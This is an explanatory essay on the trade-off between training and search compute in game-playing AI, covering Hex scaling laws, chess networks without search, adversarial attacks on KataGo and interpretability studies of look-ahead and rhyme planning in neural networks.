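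## The view that learning and search can replace each other

Hassabis and Graepel both expect search to give language models something that more training won't. Other researchers think of search and learned evaluation as two ways of using computing power, one during the game and the other before it. Tesauro was already describing game programs this way in 1995. If search and training are interchangeable, a system that never searches isn't missing an ability, and enough extra training should make up for the lack of search.

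### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more computing power becomes available, and the methods that can use it do better. In notes on the essay, the scientist Michael Nielsen names search and learning as the main methods that exploit computing power.

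Sutton claims that search and learning both replace handwritten knowledge, which is weaker than saying that they can replace each other. He also oversimplifies the history of computer chess. He writes that the methods that beat Kasparov relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. But most chess programmers had switched to full-width search by the 1980s, and Deep Blue's team added chess knowledge as well as speed before the 1997 match. The dismay came mostly from AI researchers like McCarthy, who had hoped chess would teach them something about thought.

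Developments since then fit Sutton's lesson better. Stockfish's developers deleted the last of its handwritten evaluation in 2024, 27 years after Deep Blue's victory.

### Brown's argument from poker

Noam Brown tried to estimate how much training a given amount of search could replace. At Carnegie Mellon University, he and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus, which beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Their earlier poker programs computed a strategy before the match and played from it almost instantly, while their human opponents stopped to think about difficult hands. In a 2024 TED talk, Brown said that letting the program search for 20 seconds in a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. In the first three years of his doctorate, he had scaled his models up by a factor of 100.

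Brown has given a similar figure for AlphaGo Zero, whose network was far weaker without search. When he joined OpenAI in 2023, he argued that a general version of such search would be worthwhile even if it made each answer cost a thousand times more, because people would pay a lot for a new cancer drug.

The figure of 100,000 must be an extrapolation, because nobody could have trained a poker model that many times larger to check. It also measures how much search added to one particular program, and search adds most when the trained strategy is crude.

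### Jones's experiments with Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones varied training and search in the same experiment. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Enlarging the board makes the game harder. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones could set perfect play at an Elo rating of zero and measure how far below it each program fell.

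Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies during training and had each play 1,024 games against every other copy on the same board size. The training took about 500 hours on ordinary graphics cards.

Ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo points between random and perfect play, whatever the size of the board. A program trained with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Jones noticed that the same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Strength rose smoothly with compute, and curves fitted to results on small boards predicted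 the results on larger ones.

Jones wondered whether other games would behave the same way. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros reported similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

The programs searched 64 positions for each move in training. Jones then had them play with searches of between 1 and 512 positions and found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times the compute at play. If T is the training compute and S the compute at play, programs of equal strength have roughly the same value of

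T^1.18 × S

because 10^1.18 is about 15. The table applies this to a program that searches 512 positions a move, assuming that its network stays the same size so that each position costs the same.

| Training compute | Positions searched per move for the same strength |
|---|---|
| 1 | 512 |
| 10 | 34 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 200 | 1 |

The trade ends there, because a program can't search less than one position.

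Whether training or search uses less compute depends on how much the program will play. Suppose training the first program takes as much compute as running its network a billion times. The second program takes nine billion more runs to train but saves 478 runs on every move, so it uses less compute in total after about 19 million moves. A company with millions of users should therefore put more compute into training, while someone with one hard problem should put more into search.

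Jones had expected computing power to improve results much more when used during play than in training, so the nearly even exchange between the two surprised him. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up.

His results allow a rough check on Brown's estimate. Search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 points. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 500 points, the network would need about 18,000 times more to match that gain without search. This is about a fifth of Brown's figure, and it assumes that training compute raises ratings in Go as it does in Hex on a small board. By either estimate, replacing search entirely would take far more training than anyone could afford, even if the rate at which training substitutes for search seems reasonable.

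### The same trade in other systems

In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson looked for similar tradeoffs in other settings. They also repeated the Hex experiment and found that the rate at which training and search compute can replace each other changes as programs approach perfect play. The table gives their estimates for tree search and three other methods. They fitted curves to limited data, so the figures are approximate.

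| Method | Extra compute | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in Hex, weak programs | 10 times more training | 40 times less at play |
| Tree search in Hex, near-perfect programs | 40 times more training | 13 times less at play |
| Training a smaller language model on more text | 16 times more training | 5 times less per answer |
| Pruning (deleting the least important weights and retraining) | 5 times more training | 10 times less per answer |
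| Writing many answers and filtering them, when checking is expensive | 28 times more per answer | 10 times less training |

Even in a game as small as Hex, training could replace search only up to a point. Making the network larger could only bring programs to within about 500 rating points of perfect play, and they needed more search to improve further.

If a computer can check answers with little computation, as when a program has to pass tests, extra computing per answer can replace much more training. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that using a million times more computing per answer might cut the computing needed for training by a factor of a thousand, but they had little confidence in this estimate because it extrapolated well beyond their data.

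They also predicted that companies with many users would keep the cost per answer low, and that stronger versions using more compute would not be available at scale. OpenAI released o1-preview to the public about a year later, and reasoning models soon became ordinary products. Their estimate of the trade-off between training and inference compute has held up better. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a language model trained with one-tenth as much compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score on difficult science questions.

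### Chess without search

Campbell had said that there was no substitute for search in chess, so chess is a good test of how far training can replace it. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score the legal moves in each position. This produced about 15 billion scores, which would have taken one processor 24 years at about a twentieth of a second each.

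They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The largest reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess. It also solved chess puzzles with difficulty ratings up to 2,867, although people usually solve puzzles by calculating a forced sequence of moves.

A better training target improved the network further. Ruoss and colleagues had divided the range of possible scores into bins and trained the network to predict the correct bin. *Stop Regressing* (2024) describes a version that spreads the target over neighbouring bins, which penalizes a near miss less than a large error. On 10,000 puzzles, the original version of the largest network had outperformed AlphaZero's network used without search, and the new version came close to AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move.

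These results don't show that training can replace search at the top level. Blitz gives people only a few minutes for a whole game, which favors a network that can choose moves almost instantly. The network's rating of 2,895 also can't be compared with Stockfish's 3,652, which comes from games between engines and uses a different scale. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), also from DeepMind, calls the network a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish but says that perfect imitation is "still beyond reach".

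Others objected that the result was not new, because Leela's networks already played well without search. Leela's developers had trained such networks with AlphaZero's method for years, and AlphaGo Zero's network had reached professional strength in Go without search in 2017. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a 15-layer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy, choosing each move in a single forward pass. In a small test, BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100.

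*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by people who train Leela's networks, says that DeepMind was copying a search engine into a network, while they wanted to build the strongest player. I think the objection is right about who came first, but DeepMind did add a public dataset and a clean measurement, since its network learned only from Stockfish's scores.

Neither approach removes search altogether. A search produced each of the 15 billion scores that DeepMind's network learned from, and Leela's networks learned from games played with tree search. "Without search" describes only how the networks play. Even then, they may do something like search, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's forward pass.

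A trained network can also do some things better than search. In one position in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, a Leela-style network recognises a fortress, in which the weaker side can hold a draw by shuffling its pieces behind a barrier. A search that looks many moves ahead finds only that the stronger side still has more material.

### Why Stockfish uses a small network

If training and search can replace each other, a developer still has to decide how much of each to use. Leela runs a large network on relatively few positions. Stockfish runs a very small network on many more positions, at the ends of a deep alpha-beta search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) traces this kind of network, called NNUE, to work that Yu Nasu published in 2018. Nasu designed it for shogi programs, and Stockfish adopted it in 2020.

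The design relies on each chess move changing very little. The original network has an input for every combination of the king's square, another piece's type and colour, and that piece's square. This makes 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs, but at most 30 are on at once, because there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings. The first layer adds up a list of weights for each input that is on. When a knight moves, one input turns off and another turns on, so the program subtracts one list and adds another instead of adding up all 30 again. It recalculates the whole sum only when the king moves. The later layers are tiny, so an ordinary processor core can still search roughly a million positions a second.

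A larger network would evaluate each position more accurately, but the program would have time to search fewer positions. Alpha-beta search gains a lot from depth, and a small network needs only to be accurate enough to compare the positions at the ends of the tree.

Stockfish's developers also train its small network on positions that a much larger network has scored, and the larger network's own training depended on search. The small network therefore compresses knowledge produced by search into a fast evaluation, which Stockfish uses in its own search. Stockfish's lead over Leela on the engine rating list suggests that, in chess at least, this combination works better than relying mostly on a large network.

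The mixture supports Sutton's main claim, since the weights come from data. But Nasu's inputs also contain human knowledge about chess. A programmer decided that a piece's value depends on where the king stands, and chose the inputs to keep the amount of computation small.

### What self-play can't learn in Nim

Both learning and search can fail on a game that a simple rule solves. One example is Nim, which Shannon used to illustrate a game with an exact evaluation. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players move the same pieces, in this case matches from shared piles. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that programs trained by AlphaZero's method have great difficulty learning Nim, and that the difficulty grows with the size of the board.

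The difficulty comes from the winning rule. With piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches, written in binary as 01, 10 and 11, each column contains two ones, so the player about to move loses against correct play. If the last pile has 2 matches instead of 3, the right-hand column contains a single one, and the player about to move wins by taking the pile of 1. A difference of one match can change who wins however many piles there are, so a network that has accounted for every pile except one can predict the winner no better than a network that has accounted for none.

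In chess, a network can begin by learning that an extra queen is good and refine its judgement from there, but in Nim it has to get the whole parity calculation right before its predictions improve at all. Self-play makes this harder, because early games between weak players often end in a win for the side that should have lost, so the network trains on wrong answers.

Search can't make up for an unreliable network on a large board. On a small board the program can search to the end of the game and find the right answer, but on a large one it has to stop early and rely on the network's guesses, so more search only gives it more guesses to average.

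A machine that applies the rule plays Nim perfectly, so human knowledge beats both of Sutton's general methods here. But the experiments used AlphaZero's method without special modifications, so they leave open whether another learning system could find the rule. *Impartial Games* limits its conclusion in the same way.

### A blind spot in Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows that superhuman Go programs have a weakness comparable to the one seen in Nim, even though Nim is an unusual game. The researchers trained a program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program modeled on AlphaZero. The adversary exploited KataGo's tendency to treat some groups of stones that form a closed ring as safe until it is too late to save them. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

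The researchers then let KataGo search up to ten million visits a move, about 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used for each move in training, and the adversary could still win. A visit is one pass of the search through a position.

Averaging evaluations in a tree search reduces a network's errors only if they differ from one position to the next. Silver and colleagues had suggested that tree search copes well with a network's occasional large errors because it averages them away, but a network that misjudges the ring does so in nearly every position the search reaches, so the average is wrong too. To correct this, the search would have to go deep enough to reach the positions where the stones are captured.

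KataGo's developer tried the other remedy and trained the program on examples of the attack, which leads to positions that people find easy to handle. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary still won 65% of its games against a December 2023 version searching 4,096 visits a move. After KataGo had trained on more of these games, another adversary won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The programs differed, so the two figures don't measure the effect of search. The second win rate was lower than those of the first adversaries, which played KataGo before this training. This suggests that the training has made the attack harder but has not removed the weakness.

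This is the clearest evidence that learning and search cannot fully replace each other. Jones's exchange rate between them describes average strength against similar opponents. An opponent looking for one shared mistake can find it even in a program that is, on average, far stronger than any person, and extra search corrects the mistake slowly.

### Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called the result an encouraging sign of human capabilities. It may not be another sign, like KataGo's blind spot, that Go programs are weaker than they look.

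The terms of the match rule that out. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which cites the Korean news agency Yonhap, Shin received a two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the handicap at about 17 points. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie had played AlphaGo without one.

Shin also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026), which is modest hardware for a match of this kind.

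| Date | Result | Shin's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won | Shin resigned |
| 19 July | Shin won | 4½ points |
| 21 July | Shin won | 11½ points |

In the first game, KataGo's opening surprised Shin on the third move, and a small mistake on move 90 forced him into a fight that he lost. For the second game, he switched to a long standard opening sequence to use up space and leave KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, he avoided fights and held on to territory, and 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits this approach for his win.

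None of these reports describes Shin using the ring attack, so the match is not evidence about the blind spot. The handicap put him about 17 points ahead, and he won the second game by 4½ points and the third by 11½, so KataGo gained roughly 12 and 6 points on him in his two wins. A player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety, so these figures overstate how much KataGo outplayed him, but they give no sign that he would have won without the handicap.

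His result was still better than people expected. Yonhap reported that most observers thought one win would be a success, and the newspaper Chosun Ilbo noted that KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, described the second game as the first official win by any player against KataGo, even counting handicap games. Shin prepares with AI programs for more than ten hours a day, and 37.5% of his moves match their suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. The three games suggest that a two-stone start is about enough for him to compete with KataGo at 20 seconds a move.

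## Whether a network plans ahead before it answers

A chess network that chooses its move in a single forward pass produces no list of positions to inspect, so the move alone doesn't show whether the network worked it out or recognised it. The same is true of a language model's next word. Critics of language models usually assume that the models only recognise patterns, and researchers have begun to test this by examining networks while they run.

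A network may hold information about later moves for several reasons. Training may have stored the right answer together with what usually follows it, much as people who hear the first half of a proverb already know the second. In that case, which one can call stored foresight, the network has not worked anything out. Or the network may work out what the board will look like a few plies later and let the result affect its move, which is look-ahead. Or it may search, as Deep Blue and AlphaZero do with an outside procedure, comparing several lines and examining more of them when the position is hard.

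### Probing and patching

Most of the chess studies use a 15-layer version of Leela's network. It keeps 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates them. In each layer, 24 attention heads carry information between squares, each using a 64 × 64 table of weights that sets how much every square takes from every other. Because the information stays attached to squares, a researcher can examine the activations for g6 halfway through the calculation. Language models have much the same structure, with tokens in place of squares.

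Probing tests whether a network's activations contain information about a future step. The researcher runs the network on thousands of positions, saves the activations, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict that step from them, such as the square where the player's next piece will land. If the probe does well on new positions, the activations contain that information.

A probe's high score doesn't prove that the network plans ahead. A flexible probe can learn to work out the answer by itself, so researchers also train one on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the scores. A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no plan.

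Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. In chess it works like this:

1. Run the network on a position and note the probability it gives to the best move.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as removing one piece, so that this move is no longer best. Run the network again and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the original position once more, but at one square in one layer, swap in the activations from the changed position.
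4. See how far the probability of the best move falls.

A large fall means that the network's output depended on the information stored for that square in that layer. Researchers usually report the fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the move. If a move starts at 50%, a fall of 1 takes it to 27% and a fall of 2 takes it to 12%. Two variants of the method are ablation, in which researchers set a number to zero instead of swapping it, and steering, in which they add a list of numbers that pushes the network towards some outcome.

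Patching shows that something at a given place matters but doesn't identify it, so a good case for look-ahead needs both methods.

### Look-ahead to the player's next move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both methods to Leela's policy network, with the outside tree search switched off. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They dropped the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also dropped those the full network got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent a winning line it had missed. That left about 22,500. When they altered the boards for patching, they kept only changes that strongly affected the full network but had little effect on the weak one.

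In one of these puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. In the early layers, patching has the largest effect at the square the researchers altered. In the middle layers, it has the largest effect at h4, where no piece lands until the third ply. In the last layers, it has the largest effect at g6, because the network's final choice depends on the activations there.

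The same pattern holds across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the destination square of the third ply lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching whichever of the 61 squares that play no special part in the puzzle has the largest effect lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information back to the present move. Its table has 4,096 entries, one of which links the destination of the third ply to the destination of the first. Setting that entry to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. The whole network has about 1.5 million such entries.

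Other heads link squares according to how a piece moves, and Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They then blocked information from leaving the third-ply square through the heads that match the moves of the piece that would land there. In the example, this stops the network from registering what a rook on h4 would attack. In 60% of the puzzles tested this way, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. This is the study's strongest evidence against memorisation, because a network that had only memorised the combination should not depend on what the rook attacks from its new square.

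Finally, a probe predicted the third ply correctly in 92% of puzzles, against 15% for a probe trained on a random network.

These figures come from positions chosen to make look-ahead likely, so they are weak evidence of how often Leela's network looks ahead in ordinary positions, where rules of thumb may be enough. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two plies end on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the two plies end on different squares. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares lines.

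### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied both questions with the same network and reported look-ahead of up to seven moves. That figure counts each side's moves separately, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move.

The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. Patching the destination square of the fifth ply affects the network's choice of move in most kinds of puzzle, strongly in some and hardly at all in others. For the seventh ply, the probe's accuracy is low, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz describes this as near the limit of what the network can do. The layer 12 head that Jenner and colleagues found also carries information back from the fifth ply when the squares follow a certain pattern, wherever in the line that pattern occurs. This head matters most when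 the line ends in checkmate, while a second head in the same layer matters more in other lines. The mechanism looks reusable but fairly specialised.

To study how the network compares lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the first square of one line made the network favour the other. Patching the square of the third ply often did the same, so the network must represent both lines at once, and the later moves of each affect its choice.

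This result is the closest thing to search in the chess studies, but it has a simpler explanation. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so when two moves share nearly all of the probability, anything that weakens one strengthens the other. Two pattern detectors, each supporting its own move, would therefore produce the same result even if the network never compared where the lines lead. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or only matching sophisticated patterns.

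The evidence is also weak on the opponent's replies, which minimax depends on. Neither study found much direct effect from patching the opponent's destination square, except where it was also one of the player's own destination squares. Cruz did find information about the replies with probes, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply in their puzzles is usually obvious. So the network may take account of replies in a way that patching doesn't detect, but there is no direct evidence that it compares one reply with another.

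### Puzzles solved inside the network and then lost

A network can look ahead correctly and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would play if it stopped after each layer, by removing what the later layers add. They had these shortened networks play each other. The network rated 993 when stopped after layer 5, 1,117 when stopped after layer 11, and 2,268 when run in full. The last three layers, which include the head that Jenner and colleagues found, add more than 1,100 points.

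In many puzzles, the winning move is the top choice in a middle layer, but those late layers replace it with another move. Using filters like those of the 2024 study, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68% of the forgotten puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead.

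The network still looked ahead on the forgotten puzzles, so a lack of look-ahead does not explain why it failed to solve them. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on these puzzles, the square of the third ply and the single entry in the layer-12 head both still mattered. A probe could still predict the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues measured how the style of play changes across the layers, using the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an old version of the engine. Early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent's king, and later layers increasingly favour moves that keep the player's own king safe. To test whether this preference caused the errors, they steered the network at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general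 set of 10,000 puzzles, it lost some it had solved before but gained more, and the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

A preference for safety is sensible in most games, and puzzles are unusual in that the safe move is often wrong. But the result is evidence against a search inside the network. Leela's network also estimates the value of a position, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the right move as better than the position after the move it played. An outside program that tried both moves and compared the values would therefore have chosen correctly nearly every time. In a single forward pass, the look-ahead is only one influence on the move, and a general preference for safety can outweigh it.

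Search outside the network corrects the mistake. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's tree search on these puzzles, using the version that produces its training data, and it put an average of 93% of its visits on the right move.

### Networks that play Sokoban

In Sokoban, the puzzle from the planning tests, the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. It can keep working on a plan over several steps, whereas Leela's policy network starts afresh at every move.

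The researchers found a representation of the plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead, and confirmed that the network uses it. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. During those steps, the network sometimes makes its character pace in cycles, which makes no progress on the level but gives the network more rounds of computation before it has to commit itself. Training encouraged this pacing. The researchers also got the trained network to work on much larger levels than those it was trained on, which would be hard to explain if it relied on memorized solutions.

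*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how the network forms its plan. The network's memory contains grids the shape of the board, and some of these grids, called path channels, each represent a direction. A high value at a square in the "right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. The weights that connect these channels encode how a push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of the game's rules.

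If a box is on the third square of a corridor and its goal is the seventh, the plan grows forward from the box, through squares 3, 4 and 5, and backward from the goal, until the two parts form an unbroken chain of pushes. Obstacles get negative values, which discourage routes that run into them.

The network learned this procedure by trial and error, without a search program or a copy of the rules to consult. Of the networks discussed here, this one comes closest to a step-by-step method that a programmer would write, although Taufeeque and colleagues call it "planning-like" and have explained only part of the network. It helps that a box's path is easy to represent on a grid, and that the network can take extra time.

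### Rhymes in language models

Researchers looking for planning in a language model need a text where they know in advance what the model should be planning. Rhyming couplets are convenient because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. Anthropic's researchers guessed that their model Claude wrote couplets word by word without much forethought.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They split the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to stand for one idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful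 habit". They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

The planned word also affected the words before it, since "like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit", not "habit". But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the company has not released the model's weights.

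Later studies used open models. Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if it meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may represent Austin early, but it would have written "is" anyway, so this would not count as backward planning.

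Their simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", those in the middle sometimes got "an" right, and the largest got it right more than 80% of the time. Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching them off made the largest model worse at choosing "an", and making them five times as strong greatly improved the choice where the models had failed.

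This is planning ahead by a single word. Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and steering could change which rhyme it aimed for. But it usually began the second line with little planning and picked up the rhyme from the first line only as it neared the end. When they steered the model towards a new rhyme, the words it then wrote didn't make that rhyme easier to reach. The model could reach it equally well from the line it had written without steering.

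### Where the studies disagree

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion, reporting implicit planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over first lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. Adding the result at a single token changed the second line's rhyme and the words leading up to it. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

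The researchers then deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the final word again. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though the line it was meant to rhyme with was gone, so the remaining words must have been leading up to it.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A model can pass the test of refilling the last word if only the few words before it fit the rhyme, as "bathed in a golden" fits "light". A model that remembers the rhyme halfway through the line would therefore pass, and Hanna and Ameisen describe roughly this behaviour. Maar and colleagues agree that planning is weaker in small models. They count any measurable shift towards the planned word as evidence of planning, while Hanna and Ameisen want the model to succeed at the task or to make the planned word clearly easier to reach.

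The studies also differ on where in the text a model stores its plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku stored it at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for a plan there in three families of open models. Their probes could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, and predicted it better in larger models. They then patched in activations from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the model's second line rhymed with the substituted word when they patched all layers at once.

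| Model | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the information that the probes had found at the line break. In the others, the information was present but had almost no effect on what the model wrote. Researchers using probes alone would have concluded that all of the largest models had a plan at the line break, which is the mistake Hanna and Ameisen had warned about. In the Gemma model, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that copy the rhyme from the end of the line to the line break. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too large for this to matter.

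Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break worked well in the same Gemma 3 model and in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but not in the others. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't use the line break but a much smaller Gemma did.

The location affects how much these experiments prove. If a model looks back at "fright" whenever it needs the rhyme, replacing "fright" with "fear" only changes the word it has to match. That shows the model retains a requirement, which is at most a form of stored foresight. A representation of "rabbit" at the line break is better evidence of planning, because "rabbit" isn't in the first line and the model has to generate it.

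### Plans for longer stretches of text

Planning a rhyme means looking only about eight tokens ahead. Planning a paragraph or an argument would be harder, and there is less evidence that networks do it.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from a model's activations at the paragraph break. They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and scored each reconstruction by its similarity to the paragraph the model actually wrote. Their better method scored 0.55, against 0.20 for a guess made without the activations. Showing the model the first five tokens of the paragraph gave 0.50, so the activations were slightly more useful for reconstructing the paragraph than its first five tokens.

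In a second model, there was little sign of the next paragraph's topic before the paragraph break. Similarity to the next topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. A method for recovering an outline of a whole document got the general subject right more than half the time but recovered few of the details. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information, so their results don't show that the model uses that information.

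In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the task affects how far ahead a model plans. They trained small language models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through a network of numbered points. They then measured how much knowing the activations before the answer reduced uncertainty about the model's state at each later token, a quantity called mutual information.

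In the grammar, this fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In path-finding it stayed high, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

Each path-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. On short paths, the activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the model didn't take as about the decoy. On long paths the ratio was only 1.45, and the model found a correct route 60% of the time, compared with 92% on short paths. So these models keep some information about an alternative they don't use, as a search would need to. But this is a correlation, and nobody changed the information about the second route to see whether the model's choice changed.

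### What would show a search inside a network

The evidence suggests that Leela's network looks a few plies ahead along one line of play, and perhaps two. It also suggests that language models plan the next word or phrase, and that some plan the end of a line of text. Neither kind of planning amounts to open-ended search.

A forward pass always takes the same amount of computation, which is one reason to doubt that it could do more. Maar and colleagues cite Kambhampati's argument that a system which spends the same time on every token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. The argument rules out a search that grows with the difficulty of the problem, but not a short look-ahead, which fits into a fixed number of layers. Leela's network passes information between squares 15 times for every move, however hard the position is.

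Even a small search of fixed size would have to compare outcomes, and an experiment could test whether a network does this. In the first section's game tree, White plays A, worth +1, because Black would answer C with the reply worth −6 instead of those worth +2 or +5. Suppose a researcher finds where a network represents the value of each final position and can change these values one at a time.

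| Change to one final position after C | Worth of C under minimax | Move a search would choose |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | A |
| Raise +5 to +9 | −6 | A |
| Raise −6 to +6 | +2 | C |

If the network plans ahead, raising the +5 should make no difference, because Black would never allow that position, but raising the −6 should switch the move to C. A network that only adds up signs in favour of each move would favour C more in both cases. The experiments so far can't distinguish these explanations, because they patch the squares of good lines and not the values of the positions at the end. The test would also show whether the network considers the opponent's best reply, for which the current evidence is weakest.

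Those values are hard to find. Sandmann and colleagues could read the network's estimate for a position by giving it that position as input, but nobody has shown whether or where the network stores an estimate for a position three plies ahead during a forward pass.

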